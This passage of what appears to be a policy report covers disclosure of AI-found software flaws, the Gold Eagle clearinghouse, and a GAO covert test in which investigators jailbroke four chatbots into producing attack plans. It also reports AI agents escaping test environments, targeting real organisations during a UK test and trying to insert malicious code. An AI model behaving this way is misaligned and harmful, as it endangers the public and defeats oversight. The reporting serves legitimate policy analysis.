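To find that out, someone would need to count reports before and after 12 June, by channel and type of finder, and adjust for new model releases. HackerOne, CERT/CC and the developers hold most of the data. Anyone doing this would still need to interpret a fall in reports carefully, because underreporting was already common in March 2025.

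### Deadlines for software flaws that AI models find

Separate rules apply when a model finds a flaw in other people's software. For flaws Anthropic reports before 1 January 2027, its deadline for publication is 90 days. In June 2026 VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed this deadline without being published. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish critical and high-severity ones after 30 days and others after 45, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. Its target for flaws already under attack is seven days. The shorter deadlines reflect the fact that attackers' tools are improving too, but they will put pressure on maintainers, who already patch these flaws more slowly than Claude finds them.

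OpenAI's plan for critical flaws in widely used software has five stages instead of a fixed deadline, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026). First, maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and test a fix. Selected distributors and hosting companies then get time to prepare. Next, responders bring in governments, and after that maintainers tell more organisations. Once the patch ships, responders publish guidance and help operators install it. The plan came out of a two-month response to flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. OpenAI is still asking maintainers how long the private period should last, since each organisation that gets an early warning could leak it.

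## August to December 2026: governments collect and publish findings

On 14 July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI. President Trump's executive order had asked officials to form it by 2 July. In November, Congress's auditors published findings about the safeguards of the four most-used chatbots.

### How Gold Eagle works

The Treasury, Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) and the Defense Department (now called the Department of War) run Gold Eagle with companies that choose to take part, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* describes how the departments share information on flaws with companies that run critical infrastructure and with open-source software groups. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed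 Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not direct companies to make them.

In August, CISA and the Treasury launched a reporting tool designed to spot duplicate reports and help confirm that flaws are real (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Both functions matter more when many people scan the same code with similar models. If five companies each report the same 12 flaws in a program, its maintainers receive 60 reports, and removing the duplicates leaves 12 to check. Confirmation then removes false alarms, like the four that curl's maintainers received from Mythos Preview.

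The administration does not appear to have published the criteria Gold Eagle uses to decide which flaws come first. McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* compares it with CISA's older Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog, which it calls useful but less dynamic. The catalog uses a simple test: whether attackers have already used a flaw. That test doesn't help rank flaws that a model has just found and nobody has attacked yet, so Gold Eagle has to estimate which of those flaws attackers will find and use.

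Ranking too many flaws as urgent can also cause damage. *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by mid-November bug hunters had logged 100,222 flaws in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 1,094 in one monthly release. That month Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked an outage on the NSA's classified network to patching. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a security company, told Reuters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing.

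In August, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that outside experts thought the government's promises about Gold Eagle were overblown, although they expected some help with deciding what to patch first. A month earlier, SC Media had noted that the administration had not said which agency would run daily operations, how it would protect sensitive data or how Gold Eagle would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Mayer Brown (2026) also found that key questions remained open.

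Data protection is probably the most important of these. A central list of unpatched flaws would be extremely valuable to a thief, and the Shadow Brokers leaks of 2016 and 2017 showed that even the NSA can lose such material. Companies may also worry about who reads their reports. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* notes that the executive order gave the NSA's director a part in the clearinghouse. The NSA also collects flaws for its own operations. Critics raise the same concern about China's 2021 rule requiring Chinese companies to report flaws, but American companies can decline to use Gold Eagle.

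### Software flaws or jailbreaks

Gold Eagle's stated job is to handle software flaws, and the functions Steptoe lists, such as coordinating scans and validating what they find, all concern such flaws. Officials do not appear to have said whether they would accept a report of a jailbreak. In its June 2026 commitments, Anthropic also treated software flaws and jailbreaks separately, promising both to join the clearinghouse and to tell officials about significant jailbreaks.

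Gold Eagle's clearinghouse for software flaws does not cover jailbreaks like the one in Amazon's report on Fable 5. Its tool would presumably have marked the report's publicly known flaws as duplicates, and the planted flaws endangered nobody. Officials were alarmed by the method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, but a jailbreak gives the clearinghouse no maintainer to notify and no patch to rank. A researcher who finds one still has no obvious federal office to report it to.

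### The GAO's covert test of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied jailbreaks at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. Its investigators posed as would-be attackers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the investigators consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They identified the four most-used platforms as of April 2026 from usage statistics. These were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The investigators randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario.

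All four platforms produced information that someone could use to plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got past them each time with already common techniques.

The agency then had to judge, without carrying out the plans, whether they would work. It asked experts which parts it could safely check, and checked those through research, surveillance and interviews. One expert commanded a bomb squad at a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Investigators also visited sites and found mistakes, including a map with misplaced roads, Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*.

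GAO used "viable" to mean that a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions". Lichtenberg notes that GAO did not test every step, so the word expresses a judgement by informed people rather than the result of a full trial. No one could responsibly establish much more than that, and GAO did more than Cisco did in its test of DeepSeek's R1.

The capability gain is harder to judge. GAO acknowledges that the information was not new, but says the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. Saving that much time would help an attacker and leave the police less time to notice. But GAO's summary of its methods does not mention a comparison group that planned the same attacks using only a search engine, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

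GAO ran only one test on each platform, so the results can't be used to rank the companies. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, said the tests were not "a statistically significant sample". If an effort like this one succeeded only half the time, four successes in four tries would still happen about 6% of the time. The results are good evidence that a patient tester could get past leading safeguards in spring 2026, but four tests are too few to estimate reliably how often.

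### What GAO withheld

GAO disclosed that the weakness existed and described the results in general terms. It did not reveal which platform had produced which plan, and it redacted specific results and details of the models to prevent misuse. ABC News reported that the companies could see the findings if they asked. GAO dated the report 16 October and released it on 18 November, roughly seven months after the tests began. That is much longer than the customary 90 days, but the companies may have had the findings for only part of that time.

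Leaving out the prompts did the public little harm, because readers can understand the result without them and the techniques were already common. Withholding the platforms' names is harder to justify as a way to prevent misuse, because if all four complied with the prompts, an attacker would learn little from knowing which one produced each plan. But naming them might have led readers to compare the companies based on a single test, which would have been a mistake.

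GAO concluded in its report that the technology "can potentially be dangerous" in its current state and that its misuse is a growing risk to national and economic security. GAO made no recommendations.

### The companies' replies and Congress's plans

Anthropic wrote to GAO that it did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It said it took the finding seriously but could not verify it. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI told ABC News that the tests had used an older version of ChatGPT. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it worked to improve safety with each release. ABC reported that all four companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring.

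Developers had replaced many of the older models by November, so the point about them is fair. But a new model may still have its predecessor's weaknesses. A public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model, for example, worked unchanged on its successor. Repeating the tests on the current versions would show whether the improvements were enough.

Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and has said one of its first hearings will cover AI risks and ways to improve safety. No US agency appears to have restricted any of the four chatbots because of the report.

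### Why the two findings had different results

By early December, officials had had less than three weeks to respond to GAO's published findings, but in June they acted on Amazon's report within about a day. Several differences between the two cases could explain the contrast.

| | Amazon report, June 2026 | GAO test, published November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible harm** | Hacking | Bombing or an attack on the electrical grid |
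| **Products** | One, released that week | Four, tested about seven months earlier |
| **How it reached officials** | Amazon told the White House and Treasury privately | GAO reported to a senator, then to the public |
| **What was already available** | Weaker models reproduced the results, according to Anthropic | The information was not new, according to GAO |
| **Response by early December** | Licence requirement, lifted after 18 days | Plans for a Senate hearing |

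The type of harm affects which legal powers are suitable. The June order used export law, which would have done little about an American planning an attack at home. But officials could have asked the companies to change or withdraw products voluntarily, as they did when OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6. The lack of a suitable law is therefore only part of the explanation.

Evidence of actual misuse does not explain the difference. Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker used Amazon's technique, but ABC News noted that authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. A separate GAO assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), describes a low-skilled attacker who used stolen credentials and several commercial AI services to break into devices in February 2026. The devices had weak passwords and no second login check, so this attacker did not need Mythos-level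 skill.

The number of companies probably mattered. Restricting the four most-used chatbots would have disrupted far more people than restricting two new models, and because GAO's results were anonymous, officials had no single product to act against. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the universal hacking jailbreak of GPT-5.5 affected only one company's model and did not lead to a restriction.

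Comparing with GPT-5.5 removes two of the differences, leaving mainly the strength of the model and the way the news travelled. In June, one official argued that models below Mythos's level posed less risk. That argument covers both GPT-5.5 and the older chatbots that GAO tested. It would also explain why officials worried about Fable 5 even though the results in Amazon's report were modest, since they were reacting to what the model might do.

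The two findings also reached different audiences. Amazon's chief executive spoke directly to the Treasury Secretary, whose administration could send a binding letter the next day. GAO works for Congress and has no power to restrict a product. A senator who receives its report can hold a hearing or propose a law, but both take months. Because GAO chose to make no recommendations, agencies also had no specific request to accept or refuse.

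The strength of the model has the most support of these explanations, followed by the direct private warning. Poor relations between Anthropic and the administration may also have contributed, and there are too few cases to separate the effects of each. A serious jailbreak of a model as strong as Fable 5 from a company on good terms with the White House would be a better test.

### Calls for standards and independent testing

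Members of Congress had been asking for a more predictable system since the summer. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on advanced models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models in July, so any such instruction did not stop all publication. The public knows CAISI's view of Fable 5's safeguards only from Anthropic's description.

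In an August letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), a group of senators criticised the administration's restrictions on models as ad hoc. They asked which legal powers officials intended to use, including whether export controls would apply to foreign nationals inside the United States, and how this would be consistent with the executive order. They also asked which agencies and officials evaluated a model's risk and decided on its release.

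Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, made broader proposals in October. They wrote to Clayton, who had also become the White House's "AI czar", and to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office. According to Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, they cited cases in which AI models had escaped test environments and broken into real organisations. The administration had by then renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the senators wanted it to lead work on measurable standards for safety and security.

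The senators also asked for federal test sites at CAISSI, the national laboratories and the Department of Energy. Testers would examine how capable models are of hacking and of contributing to biological and chemical threats, and check whether models break rules or escape from test environments. Universities, independent research organisations and qualified companies could take part.

AI companies and auditors they choose do almost all of this testing. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in September that METR had investigated the intrusion into Hugging Face at OpenAI's invitation. Non-disclosure agreements let such auditors publish some findings, including those on potentially catastrophic risks, but restrict what they can say about others. A federal test site could reduce the companies' control over who tests their models and what the public learns. The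 public would learn less from it if the government kept the results secret, as it has with the testing framework it agreed with OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

Days after the senators' letter, CISA, the NSA and other agencies published guidance on securing the environments where developers test models. The guidance, which is voluntary, also recommended independent testing, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). More testers would find more jailbreaks, and officials would still need a procedure for deciding which ones justify a restriction.

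### Practice in Britain, the European Union and China

Britain relies mainly on cooperation between its testing body, UK AISI, and the developers. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had given the British government prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models without guardrails. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to Claude and to its classifier for detecting jailbreaks. The researchers found several ways past Claude's protections, including a new universal jailbreak. As with GPT-5.5, they reported the weaknesses to a developer that had invited the testing and could work on fixing them.

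According to a letter to Anthropic from Representative Casar's office, the institute revealed on 4 August that agents running on Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of its own cybersecurity tests. One agent reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The institute's disclosure is a useful precedent, because a government that asks companies to report such incidents is more credible if it reports its own.

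The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The duty would probably not have covered GAO's test or Amazon's report, since neither led to an attack.

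China's rules apply to some weaknesses earlier. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers its service has produced illegal content must stop the output, correct the problem (for example, by retraining the model) and report it to the authorities. A successful jailbreak could trigger this duty before anyone is hurt. But the measures are also part of China's censorship system, and "illegal content" includes political speech as well as instructions for violence. A separate 2021 rule covers the reporting of flaws in network products.
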